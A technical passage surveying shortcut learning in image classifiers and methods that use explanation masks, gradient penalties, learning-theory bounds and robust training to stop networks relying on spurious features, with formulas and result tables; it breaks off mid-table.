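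The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To confirm that a network used the signal, they added it to images from other classes and required more than 85% of the predictions to switch to the class it was planted in. In the normal networks used as controls, less than 10% of predictions switched. They then compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

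For input gradients on tagged hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.65 for networks that used the tag and 0.56 for networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs it was 0.71 and 0.76, so the maps highlighted the tag slightly more when the network ignored it. Users therefore could not conclude much from seeing the tag highlighted. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background. No map can highlight the tag if it is absent from the images a user inspects.

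In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, said whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives their median ratings of a classifier that relied on a shortcut. SmoothGrad averages input gradients over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept the user specifies in advance.

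| What participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people less enthusiastic about the classifier, but only those who knew what to look for and had TCAV scores rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) points out that networks can use patterns that people cannot perceive, and no display would reveal these shortcuts.

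A visible shortcut can go unnoticed for years, even in heavily studied data. Researchers had been using ImageNet for over a decade when *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reported that many pictures of cartons in its training set carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

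### When one shortcut replaces another

A network trained to ignore one shortcut may turn to another. Friedrich and colleagues may have seen this in the skin-lesion photographs. After they penalised the coloured patches, a Grad-CAM map highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which they had not previously considered. They count this as a benefit because the correction exposed a new problem. But the corrected network may be relying on the corners, and a single map is not enough to tell whether it used them more than before.

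The linear example, with its core feature $x_1$ and spurious feature $x_2$, shows why an increase is likely. Now add a second spurious feature, $x_3$, which equals the target $y$ plus noise of variance 0.1, compared with 0.25 for $x_1$. Ordinary training still puts all the weight on the noise-free $x_2$ and none on $x_3$. If a strong penalty removes $x_2$, training minimises

$$(1-w_1-w_3)^2+0.25\,w_1^2+0.1\,w_3^2,$$

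which gives $w_1=0.27$ and $w_3=0.67$. The model now relies mainly on a shortcut that it had not used before. When both shortcuts become independent of $y$, its error is 1.04. That is about half the 2.0 of ordinary training, but five times the 0.20 that a model could reach from the core feature alone.

Li and colleagues measured this effect in neural networks. Each picture in their UrbanCars dataset shows an urban or a rural type of car, and both the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, match the type 95% of the time. They tested methods other than explanation penalties. One of these, group distributionally robust optimisation, needs a label for the shortcut in each image and gives more weight to the groups where the network does worst. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both shortcuts do not match the car.

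| Shortcut labels available | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Correcting for one shortcut more than doubled the loss from the other. The three other methods that used shortcut labels also increased this loss, by between 1.2 and 3.9 times. Partial correction still helped when both cues were misleading, as it does in the linear example, but it made the network worse on pictures where only the uncorrected cue was misleading. Li and colleagues did not test a gradient penalty on UrbanCars. A mask over the background alone leaves the second object just as available to the network, so there is little reason to expect a different result.

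## A learning theory of explanation constraints, 2023

An explanation penalty acts only on annotated inputs, and for years researchers could only test by experiment whether its effect carried over to other inputs. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) proved that it does under certain conditions, and calculated how far such a constraint can reduce the number of labelled examples needed. They used statistical learning theory, which studies how closely a model's performance on a random sample matches its performance on further examples from the same source.

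### Turning explanations into constraints

Pukdee and colleagues define an explanation as any function $g(h,x)$ that maps a model $h$ and an input $x$ to a list of numbers, such as the input gradient. A *constraint set* $C(x)$ contains the explanations that a person would accept at $x$. For an annotation mask, it contains every gradient whose entries inside the mask are zero. Another constraint set could contain every gradient that is larger for one feature than for another, which resembles HINT's ranking of image regions.

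A *surrogate loss* $\phi(h,x)$ measures how badly the model violates the constraint. It is never negative, and it is zero when the explanation lies in $C(x)$. The 2017 gradient penalty is one such loss. Computing it requires no label, so the $k$ inputs with masks can be different from the $n$ inputs with labels. Training minimises the error on the labelled examples while keeping the average surrogate loss on the annotated inputs at or below a threshold $\tau$. A threshold above zero allows for mistakes in the annotation.

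### When a constraint carries over to new inputs

A flexible model might satisfy the constraint on the annotated inputs and violate it everywhere else. The risk grows with the variety of patterns that the available models can fit, which *Rademacher complexity* measures with coin flips. Take $n$ random inputs and flip a coin to give each one a value $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1. Then find the model whose outputs agree best with these meaningless values. The complexity of a class of models $\mathcal H$ is this best agreement, averaged over samples and coin flips:

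$$R_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right].$$

A class with only one model scores 0, because its agreement with random values averages out, while a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 outputs scores 1. Linear models with a weight vector of length at most $B$ score at most $B/\sqrt n$ on $n$ inputs of length 1. With $B=1$, this bound is 0.1 for 100 inputs and 0.01 for 10,000.

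Suppose a model satisfies the constraint exactly on $k$ random annotated inputs. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its average surrogate loss on new inputs from the same source is at most

$$2R_k(\mathcal G)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2k}},$$

where $\mathcal G$ contains the function $\phi(h,\cdot)$ for every available model $h$. The result is an application of a standard bound, for which *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) provides a computer-checked proof. The bound requires losses between 0 and 1, so a squared gradient would first need rescaling or a cap.

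The second term allows for an unlucky sample. At 95% confidence, it is 0.33 for 20 annotated inputs, 0.12 for 150 and 0.05 for 1,000. The first term depends on the models. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so checking one input is enough to tell whether the model satisfies a gradient constraint. For a very flexible network, the first term can be so large that the bound gives no guarantee. Varga and colleagues had raised the same concern about gradient penalties.

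The guarantee also covers only the average loss. If the surrogate loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, a bound of 0.05 allows the model to use the spurious feature on 5% of new inputs. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) studies the stricter problem of constraints that apply at each point. Its analysis also assumes that average losses on a sample approach their true values for all models at once, and it gives a shrinking Rademacher complexity as one way to verify this.

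Annotation also cannot show what the model should ignore in a new image if one image's mask gives no information about another's. A rule such as "the corners never matter" avoids this problem, because a program can check it on any unlabelled image. The masks for Decoy MNIST are an intermediate case, since they follow a pattern but no formula gives the mask for an unseen image. Pukdee and colleagues cover such cases by assuming that some known class of functions, such as two-layer networks, can approximate the unknown surrogate loss. The complexity of that class then replaces $R_k(\mathcal G)$ in the bound, so complicated constraints need more annotated inputs than simple ones.

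### Fewer candidate models, fewer labels

A constraint can improve prediction by reducing the number of models that training has to choose between. Write $\mathcal H_t$ for the models whose average surrogate loss over all inputs is at most $t$, $h^*_t$ for the most accurate of them, and $\varepsilon$ for the bound in the previous formula. The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained model $h$ satisfies

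$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon})+2R_n(\mathcal H_{\tau+\varepsilon})+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Without a constraint, the first term is the error of the best model in the whole class $\mathcal H$, and the second is $2R_n(\mathcal H)$. The constraint lowers the second term, because a smaller class fits fewer random patterns. But a wrong or overly strict constraint can raise the first term by excluding the best models.

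Explanations are most useful when labels are scarce, because the complexity term is then large and the constraint helps by reducing it. As the number of labels grows without limit, the term vanishes even without the constraint, but any loss from excluding good models remains.

The term $\varepsilon$ appears because $k$ inputs give only an estimate of a model's average violation. No model has a negative average, so the theorem is informative only if the threshold $\tau$ is at least $\varepsilon$. With 20 annotated inputs, $\tau$ must therefore be at least 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate theorem covers $\tau = 0$, but it assumes that some available model classifies perfectly and never violates the constraint.

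According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), known upper bounds on the Rademacher complexity of deep networks are too loose to describe how well the networks generalise, and for two-class problems the complexity itself is probably close to 1. If so, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the constraint shrinks the class drastically. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) adds that earlier attempts to prove learnability for constrained problems produced bounds with constants that do not vanish.

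### How much a gradient constraint saves

For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues calculated the saving for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, and the constraint requires this vector to lie within an angle $\tau$ of a reference direction. The complexity is then at most

$$\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\left(p\sin\tau+\frac{1-p}{2}\right),\qquad p=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

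where erf is the standard error function. With $d=100$ and $\sin\tau=0.3$, an angle of about 17 degrees, $p$ is 0.997 and the bracket is 0.30. The bound therefore falls to 30% of its unconstrained value $B/\sqrt n$. Since it shrinks with the square root of $n$, about 9% as many labels ($0.3^2$) give the same complexity bound.

The constraint lowers the bound more in high dimensions because two random directions are then almost always nearly perpendicular. Fitting coin flips means pointing the weights along a random direction, and a weight vector confined to a narrow cone can hardly do so. With only 10 dimensions, the same angle lowers the bound to 37%. The reduction is also smaller if the inputs already lie mostly along the reference direction, because the constraint then adds less to what the data show.

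The 9% figure applies only to the complexity term. The last term of the main theorem does not shrink with the constraint. With $B=1$, 95% confidence and unlimited annotated inputs, the sum of the two terms falls by only about a quarter, so reaching the same total as without the constraint takes 57% as many labels.

An annotation mask also provides far less information than knowing the right weights to within 17 degrees. A mask that forbids 10 of 100 features leaves a linear model with 90. By the standard bound for linear models, this multiplies the complexity by $\sqrt{0.9}$, so the model needs 90% as many labels. A mask therefore saves many labels only if it covers most of the input. This fits the large saving in the Toy Color experiment of 2017, where the mask covered everything except the corners.

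The result for neural networks covers two-layer networks with $m$ hidden ReLU units and output weights whose absolute values sum to at most $B$. The constraint requires the network's gradient to stay within $\tau$ of a reference network's gradient at almost every input. It changes the complexity bound from $2BC/\sqrt n$ to $3\tau mC/\sqrt n$, where $C^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of the inputs. The new bound is lower when $\tau<2B/(3m)$, or two thirds of the average weight per unit. For 10 units with an average weight of 1 and $\tau=0.1$, it is 15% of the bound without the constraint.

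The proof uses the jump in a ReLU unit's contribution to the gradient where the unit switches on. If a unit switches on where no unit of the reference network does, the two networks' gradients differ by the unit's whole weight in some region, so that weight can be at most $\tau$. Every unit must therefore either have a tiny weight or nearly copy a unit of the reference network.

Anyone who could specify such a constraint would almost have the finished network already. The constraint also has to hold nearly everywhere, and Pukdee and colleagues enforce this by making the surrogate loss infinite wherever it fails. The earlier result about $k$ annotated inputs requires losses between 0 and 1, so it cannot be used to establish this condition from a finite set of annotations. Pukdee and colleagues leave weaker losses for two-layer networks to future work.

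### Training with unlabelled data

In these experiments, computing the updates for a surrogate loss on input gradients took 2.5 times as long as for the prediction error. Pukdee and colleagues therefore separate the two tasks between a teacher model $f$ and a student model $h$, which training updates in turn. With $\ell$ for the difference between two outputs, and $N$ for the number of unlabelled inputs, the teacher minimises

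$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i),h(x_i)\big)+\lambda\max\Big(0,\ \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi(f,x_j)-\tau\Big).$$

The teacher stays close to the current student on the unlabelled inputs but moves towards satisfying the constraint on the annotated ones. The next student then learns to predict the true labels on the $n$ labelled examples and to match the teacher's outputs on the unlabelled ones. Only the teacher requires the compute-intensive gradients, and it can be a smaller network than the student.

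The researchers first tested this on artificial data with 100 input features. A randomly generated two-layer network with 10 hidden units supplied the right answers, and its exact gradients at 20 inputs served as the explanations. Another 1,000 inputs were unlabelled. The teacher-student method had the lowest error when labels were scarce. With enough labels, it only matched self-training, in which a network learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data, without explanations.

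Pukdee and colleagues also measured how closely each network's gradients matched the true ones on new inputs. The teacher-student method came closest. Adding the surrogate loss directly to the training loss, as the 2017 method does, gave a worse match, which they attribute to a failure to generalise from the annotated inputs. Twenty gradients in 100 dimensions were apparently too few to constrain the network on other inputs, and the unlabelled data helped to extend the constraint to them.

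The advantage shrank as the number of input features grew, whereas the linear theorem predicts a larger saving in higher dimensions. The two findings are compatible because the theorem assumes that the model satisfies the constraint, which is harder when the gradient has more entries.

Exact gradients are rarely available, so the researchers also classified texts from YouTube and Yelp, with 500 unlabelled and 150 annotated examples. The explanations were approximate gradients of a simple rule, such as one that treats the word "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. Averaged over 40 runs, the teacher-student method beat the alternatives at most of the label counts tested. The comparison with self-training suggests that the explanations helped in addition to the unlabelled data, but the researchers did not run a control with meaningless gradients.

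### The same distribution in training and use

The main theorem assumes that the training examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution. It can show why a model trained with explanations needs fewer labels, but not why explanations would protect it against distribution shift, which is the usual reason for penalising reliance on a shortcut.

These aims conflict in the earlier linear example. Under training conditions, the best model relies on the spurious feature alone. By the theorem's standard, a constraint forbidding that feature is wrong because it excludes the best model, and more labels cannot remove the resulting error. Under test conditions, however, the same constraint removes nine tenths of the error.

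Part of the theory can still help under distribution shift. The result about annotated inputs applies whatever source the inputs come from, and the inputs need no labels. A developer could therefore collect unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, annotate them, and obtain a guarantee that the model will mostly respect the constraint there, though not that its predictions will be accurate.

An extension from the same group, *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* (Sam, Pukdee and colleagues, 2024), did include a test under shift. It used Bayesian networks, which average the predictions of many plausible settings of the weights. Such a network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights chosen before it sees any labels. The researchers used unlabelled data to learn a prior that favours weights with a low surrogate loss. On Decoy MNIST, this lowered the surrogate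 loss for background gradients from 1.06 to 0.44, but raised accuracy only from 76.4% to 78.2%. In Friedrich and colleagues' comparison, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from a similar starting point to 98.8%, though with a different network. Reducing the surrogate loss by more than half was evidently not enough to remove the shortcut.

### What an attribution can reveal

The theory assumes that the explanation is worth constraining. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some common attributions can reveal nothing about how a model responds to a feature near a given input. Their result covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the reference. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution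 that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients, expected gradients and SHAP (which averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features) have both properties.

A model with one input shows the problem when it is explained by integrated gradients at $x=2$ with a reference of 0. The constant function $f(x)=1$ and the function $f(x)=|x-1|$ both output 1 at each of these points, so completeness gives both an attribution of zero. A penalty on the attribution at $x=2$ would therefore be the same for both, even though the second function changes as fast as the input does and the first doesn't depend on it.

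Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two kinds of behaviour near the input, provided that the class of models is rich enough, as it is for ReLU networks of reasonable size. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model is sensitive to a feature. *Sensitivity* is the chance of detecting a model that is, and *specificity* is the chance of clearing one that is not, each in the worst case over models. The theorem states that

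$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

This is a worst case, and ordinary training might never produce the troublesome models. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and varied single features by up to 10% of their range in each direction. In almost all the experiments, integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at identifying the features that mattered. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image features were single pixels, so the result is weaker evidence about whole patches.

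Extra assumptions avoid the impossibility. If the model is linear, all these attributions recover its behaviour. Plain gradients also succeed for any differentiable model if the change in the input is small enough, so the theorem does not apply to the 2017 penalty in the immediate neighbourhood of an input. For larger changes, one can query the model repeatedly, provided that its output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as its input (an $L$-Lipschitz model). With $N$ random queries, the chance of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ is

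$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{N}.$$

For one feature with $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five queries give a 92% chance. For ten features together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of just over 90% takes about 20,000 queries, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Checking a whole patch of pixels this way is therefore impractical.

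Plain gradients have a related weakness. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample that the model's prediction at the explained input did not already rule out. They prove that a gradient is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, even if the size of its gradients is limited. This is because altering the function in a tiny region around the input can produce any permitted gradient there without changing the predictions on the sample. The same holds for any finite number of explanations.

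A gradient at one input tells us about the output nearby if there is also a limit on how fast the gradient can change. If it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance and a penalty has made it zero at one input, moving a distance $r$ from there changes the output by at most $\beta r^2/2$. With $\beta=1$ and $r=0.1$, that is 0.005. ReLU networks have no such limit, because their gradients jump wherever a unit switches on. In practice, training has to make the model smoother, and *Use perturbations when learning from explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) argues that methods based on local explanations need so much smoothing that performance suffers.

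## Penalties that hold around each input, 2023 to 2026

A model can satisfy a gradient penalty at every training input and still rely on the spurious feature. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+\frac{3x_2-x_2^3}{2},$$

where $x_1$ is the core feature and $x_2$ is the spurious one. In the training data, $x_2$ is always −1 or +1. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $1.5(1-x_2^2)$, which is zero at both values, so the gradient penalty of 2017 is zero on every example. But changing $x_2$ from −1 to +1 raises the output by 2. The whole rise happens between the two values, where there are no training examples.

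Expected gradients would detect this dependence because they are computed along straight lines between training examples. For an input with $x_2=1$, half of the reference examples have $x_2=-1$, and the average attribution is 1. Since 2023, researchers have instead tried constraining the model throughout a region around each training input.

### Fragile gradients

In deep networks, gradients can change completely over very short distances. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, looked for tiny changes to a photograph that would turn its explanation into an arbitrary target picture. With $g$ for the network's output, $h$ for the explanation and $h^t$ for the target, they minimised

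$$\|h(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2$$

over the altered image $x'$. The second term keeps the output the same. They ran this on 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods, including input gradients and integrated gradients. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals, and the predicted class never changed, but the explanations closely resembled the targets. One target was a picture of a sentence announcing that someone had manipulated the explanation.

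The cause is the curvature of the surface on which the output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the direction changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance along the surface. ReLU networks have kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation when computing the explanation restored the original maps, but this changes only the explanation shown to a user, while a penalty has to change the network itself.

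These altered images were chosen deliberately, so they do not show how often gradients mislead on ordinary inputs. The underlying problem remains, though. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that gradients are irregular because standard training does not constrain them, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links their fragility to curvature.

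### Why a gradient penalty needs a smooth model

Limiting curvature would prevent the failure in the cubic example. If the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero at −1 and +1 and changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the output can change by at most $\beta$ between those points. Guaranteeing that the effect of $x_2$ is at most 0.1 therefore requires $\beta\le0.1$, whereas the cubic has $\beta=3$.

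Developers usually smooth a network with weight decay, which penalises large weights and affects every feature. If the output has to rise from a flat 0 to a flat 1 as the core feature crosses a gap of 0.2, the gradient must change at a rate of at least 100. A network smooth enough for the explanation penalty to work on $x_2$ could not learn such a steep rise.

Heo and colleagues derived a similar result for Gaussian processes, models that assign probabilities to whole functions. A length scale $\theta$ sets how far an input must move before the function's value changes much. They fitted a function of two features and required its gradient with respect to the spurious feature to be zero at every training point. According to their theorem, changing that feature by $\delta$ still changes the output by at least

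$$2\delta s\cdot\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $s$ is the expected value of $1/\theta^2$ and $\Theta$ means "of the order of". Reducing this change requires a small $s$, and so a very smooth function. The proof uses approximations that hold only when $\delta$ is small compared with the distance to the training points, so the formula is better read as a scaling rule than as a strict bound.

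The same effect appeared in a small neural network trained on two-dimensional data. Without weight decay, the gradient penalty made the decision boundary run in the right direction at each training point, but the boundary curved between points. Strong weight decay straightened it. The penalty alone can also flatten a model, because shrinking all the gradients also shrinks those inside the mask.

### Training on altered irrelevant regions

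Heo and colleagues proposed constraining the predictions instead of the gradients. With $m$ for the mask of irrelevant inputs and $\ell$ for the prediction error, they minimise

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y\big).$$

Each masked value may move by up to $\kappa$, and the network must still give the right answer after the most harmful combination of moves. This resembles CAIPI's counterexamples, but uses the worst change instead of a random one. In the cubic example, $\kappa=2$ allows $x_2$ to move from +1 to −1, which changes the output by the full 2. With $\kappa=0.5$, moving $x_2$ towards −1 changes the output by only 0.31, so the choice of $\kappa$ matters.

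Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a neural network, so they tried three approximations. The simplest averages the error over random noise in the masked region. The second, projected gradient descent, takes seven steps in the direction that most increases the error, but it can miss the worst case. The third, interval bound propagation, calculates a range that is certain to contain every possible output.

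Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. If $x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1)$ outputs a value between 0 and 2. The procedure passes these intervals through each layer to the class scores, then trains the network on the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. The limits are always valid but can be loose. If the next layer subtracts one copy of this unit from an identical copy, the result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. The limits get looser with each layer, so Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers.

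A second theorem gives their reason for expecting to need less smoothing. It limits the spurious feature's effect to an amount proportional to $C$, the largest distance along that feature between any input and the nearest one on which training achieved low error. Training that covers the region well makes $C$ small, even if the function is not especially smooth.

Covering a large region is hard, though. Suppose that $D$ spurious features all equal the target $y$, and that the core feature is $y$ plus noise of variance 0.25. A linear model trained with random noise of variance 1 on the spurious features gives the core feature a weight of $4/(D+4)$. The weight is 0.8 with one spurious feature but only 0.04 with 100. The noise is independent in each feature, so it averages out over the 100 copies, and their mean still predicts $y$ almost perfectly.

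Gradient penalties suffer from the same dilution in a linear model, where noise, like counterexamples, acts like a gradient penalty. The strength of that penalty equals the variance of the noise. But a developer can set a gradient penalty's strength to 1,000, while Heo and colleagues tried noise with a variance of at most 4. An exact worst-case search would also avoid the dilution in a linear model, because it can move all the copies in the same direction. In a neural network, finding those moves gets harder as the masked region grows.

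They therefore combined the two approaches by adding the gradient penalty to the loss above.

### Results of combining the two

The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. In this version of Decoy MNIST, the digit fills half of each training image and a coloured decoy that reveals the label fills the other half, with the sides chosen at random. In the test set, the decoy indicates a wrong digit. In the leaf images, a uniform value replaces the background. The skin lesions are the ISIC photographs with coloured patches. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) is the reweighting method that Li and colleagues tested on UrbanCars, and it uses group labels instead of masks.

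| Training method | Decoy MNIST, half-image decoy | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Group DRO | 28.1% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| CDEP | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Projected gradient descent + gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
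| Interval bounds + gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

On Decoy MNIST, neither the gradient penalty nor interval bounds got much above 50% alone, but together they almost solved the task. The gradients suggest that the penalty made the network insensitive to nearly everything, while interval bounds made it rely on the digit without fully suppressing the decoy. With the penalty, the typical gradient in the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient in the digit half. With interval bounds, the decoy gradient was 6.7, but this was only 5% of the digit gradient.

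The combination needs a large enough region around each input. Reducing the permitted change from 3 to 0.1 lowered worst-group accuracy from 95.8% to 30.0%. Heo and colleagues also chose their settings using validation images in which the decoy indicated the wrong class, and developers often don't have such images.

The skin-lesion gains are less convincing. Ordinary networks did worst on benign lesions without a patch. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on this group from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on malignant lesions, which never have patches, from 79.6% to 63.2%. A network that classified more lesions as benign would show the same pattern. The average over these two groups was 67.8% with ordinary training, 65.2% with the gradient penalty and 70.0% with the best combined method. Most of the improvement in the worst group therefore reflects a different balance between the two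 types of error.

The networks still relied on the patches. Painting over the patches with their average colour reduced accuracy on those benign lesions from 99.0% to 62.2% for projected gradient descent and from 99.6% to 82.5% for interval bounds with the gradient penalty. *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that high worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network ignores the spurious feature.

The clearest result on ordinary photographs came from six ImageNet classes with human-checked masks. Adding noise to the irrelevant regions lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 96.4% to 87.5%. When the network was trained with both projected gradient descent and the gradient penalty, accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.8%. The gradient penalty alone reduced accuracy to 88.3% even without noise, as expected from the argument about excessive smoothing.

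On the skin lesions, training with projected gradient descent took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training, or 7.0 times as long with the gradient penalty added. Training with interval bounds took 2.2 times as long, about the same as with the gradient penalty alone, and training with both interval bounds and the gradient penalty took 3.5 times as long.

### Masks or group labels

Group labels record whether each image contains the shortcut, not where it is. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is unfair to group DRO, because a mask contains more information. Group DRO also needs training examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label. The half-image decoy matches the label in every training image, so reweighting those images cannot make the decoy less predictive.

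The 28.1% for group DRO on Decoy MNIST is also doubtful. One of the gradient-penalty runs in the paper's appendix has the same figure, standard deviation and average accuracy, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

Group labels work better on the usual benchmarks, whose training sets do contain exceptions. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) found that methods using group labels did considerably better than ordinary training. Retraining only the last layer on a balanced set of images was consistently competitive, and sometimes better. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that last-layer retraining is simpler than group DRO and needs fewer group labels, but works only if the model has already learned the core feature through ordinary training.

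Exceptions can also be too rare to be useful. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that a handful of images cannot represent the variety within a group, and that every additional shortcut splits the groups further. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested these conditions with small datasets and very few exceptions, even in the validation data. Methods based on explanations generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent of them expands the training data with counterfactual images, which are copies altered just enough to change the model's prediction. Delzer and Bender did not test a penalty with masks over the input, so their result supports using explanations more than it supports using them in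 such a penalty. They also found that with so few exceptions, the validation data was unreliable for choosing settings.

Masks are therefore most useful when the shortcut almost never fails in training but occupies a region that someone can mark. If the shortcut fails on enough examples, group labels are simpler to collect.

### Penalising the worst gradient nearby

Ghitu and colleagues returned to penalising gradients, but applied the penalty to the largest gradient in a region. Their method, *robustly right for the right reasons* (R4), minimises

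$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_xf(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|.$$

The search changes only the masked features, and the penalty measures only their gradients. In the cubic example, with $x_2$ limited to $[-1, 1]$, the penalty is zero for $\epsilon=0$, as in the 2017 method. It is 0.29 for $\epsilon=0.1$ and 1.5 for $\epsilon=1$, which is large enough for the search to reach the steepest point, $x_2=0$.

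If training reduces this largest gradient to $\delta$, moving the masked features by a distance $\epsilon$ can change the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=1$, the regions around −1 and +1 meet in the middle, so changing $x_2$ from −1 to +1 alters the output by at most $2\delta$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the penalty doesn't cover most of the gap between them. This bound doesn't require limiting how sharply the model responds to the core feature, which is the advantage over general smoothing.

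The published bound is slightly larger, $\delta\epsilon(1+\epsilon/2)$, because Ghitu and colleagues add a term for curvature. Their proof assumes that small gradients imply small second derivatives, which is false. For example, $0.0001\sin(100x)$ has a gradient of at most 0.01 but a second derivative of up to 1. The simpler argument does not need this assumption.

They also argue that R4 handles large masks better than perturbation training. For a linear model with $k$ irrelevant features, their upper bound on the spurious weights after perturbation training grows with $\sqrt k$. But the $\sqrt k$ factor appears because the proof considers each feature separately. Perturbing all the features at once gives a bound without it, so any advantage of R4 must come from how well training finds the worst case in practice.

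R4 has three versions. The first samples random points in the region and uses the worst one, and the second searches for the worst point by gradient ascent. Both can underestimate the largest gradient in the region. The third calculates a guaranteed upper limit on the gradient, using a technique from *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022).

Wicker and colleagues apply interval bound propagation to both the forward and backward passes. The derivative of a ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If a unit's input interval includes both signs, its derivative is given the interval from 0 to 1. Multiplying these intervals back through the layers gives a range for each input gradient and takes about as much compute as four forward passes. As with predictions, the range contains every possible value but is usually wider than it needs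 to be.

Ghitu and colleagues' formulas for the three versions measure how much the gradient changes within the region, not how large it becomes. Taken literally, they would not penalise $x_1+3x_2$, because its gradient is the same everywhere. A working version also has to penalise the gradient's size, as the main objective does.

### Results on six datasets

The table gives worst-group accuracy on four of the six datasets. Decoy MNIST here has small squares in the corners, as in 2017. Decoy Derm adds coloured squares to pictures of skin lesions.

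| Training method | Decoy MNIST, corner decoy | Decoy Derm | Skin lesions (ISIC) | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Gradient penalty, averaged over noise | 85.3% | 70.8% | 64.6% | 61.9% |
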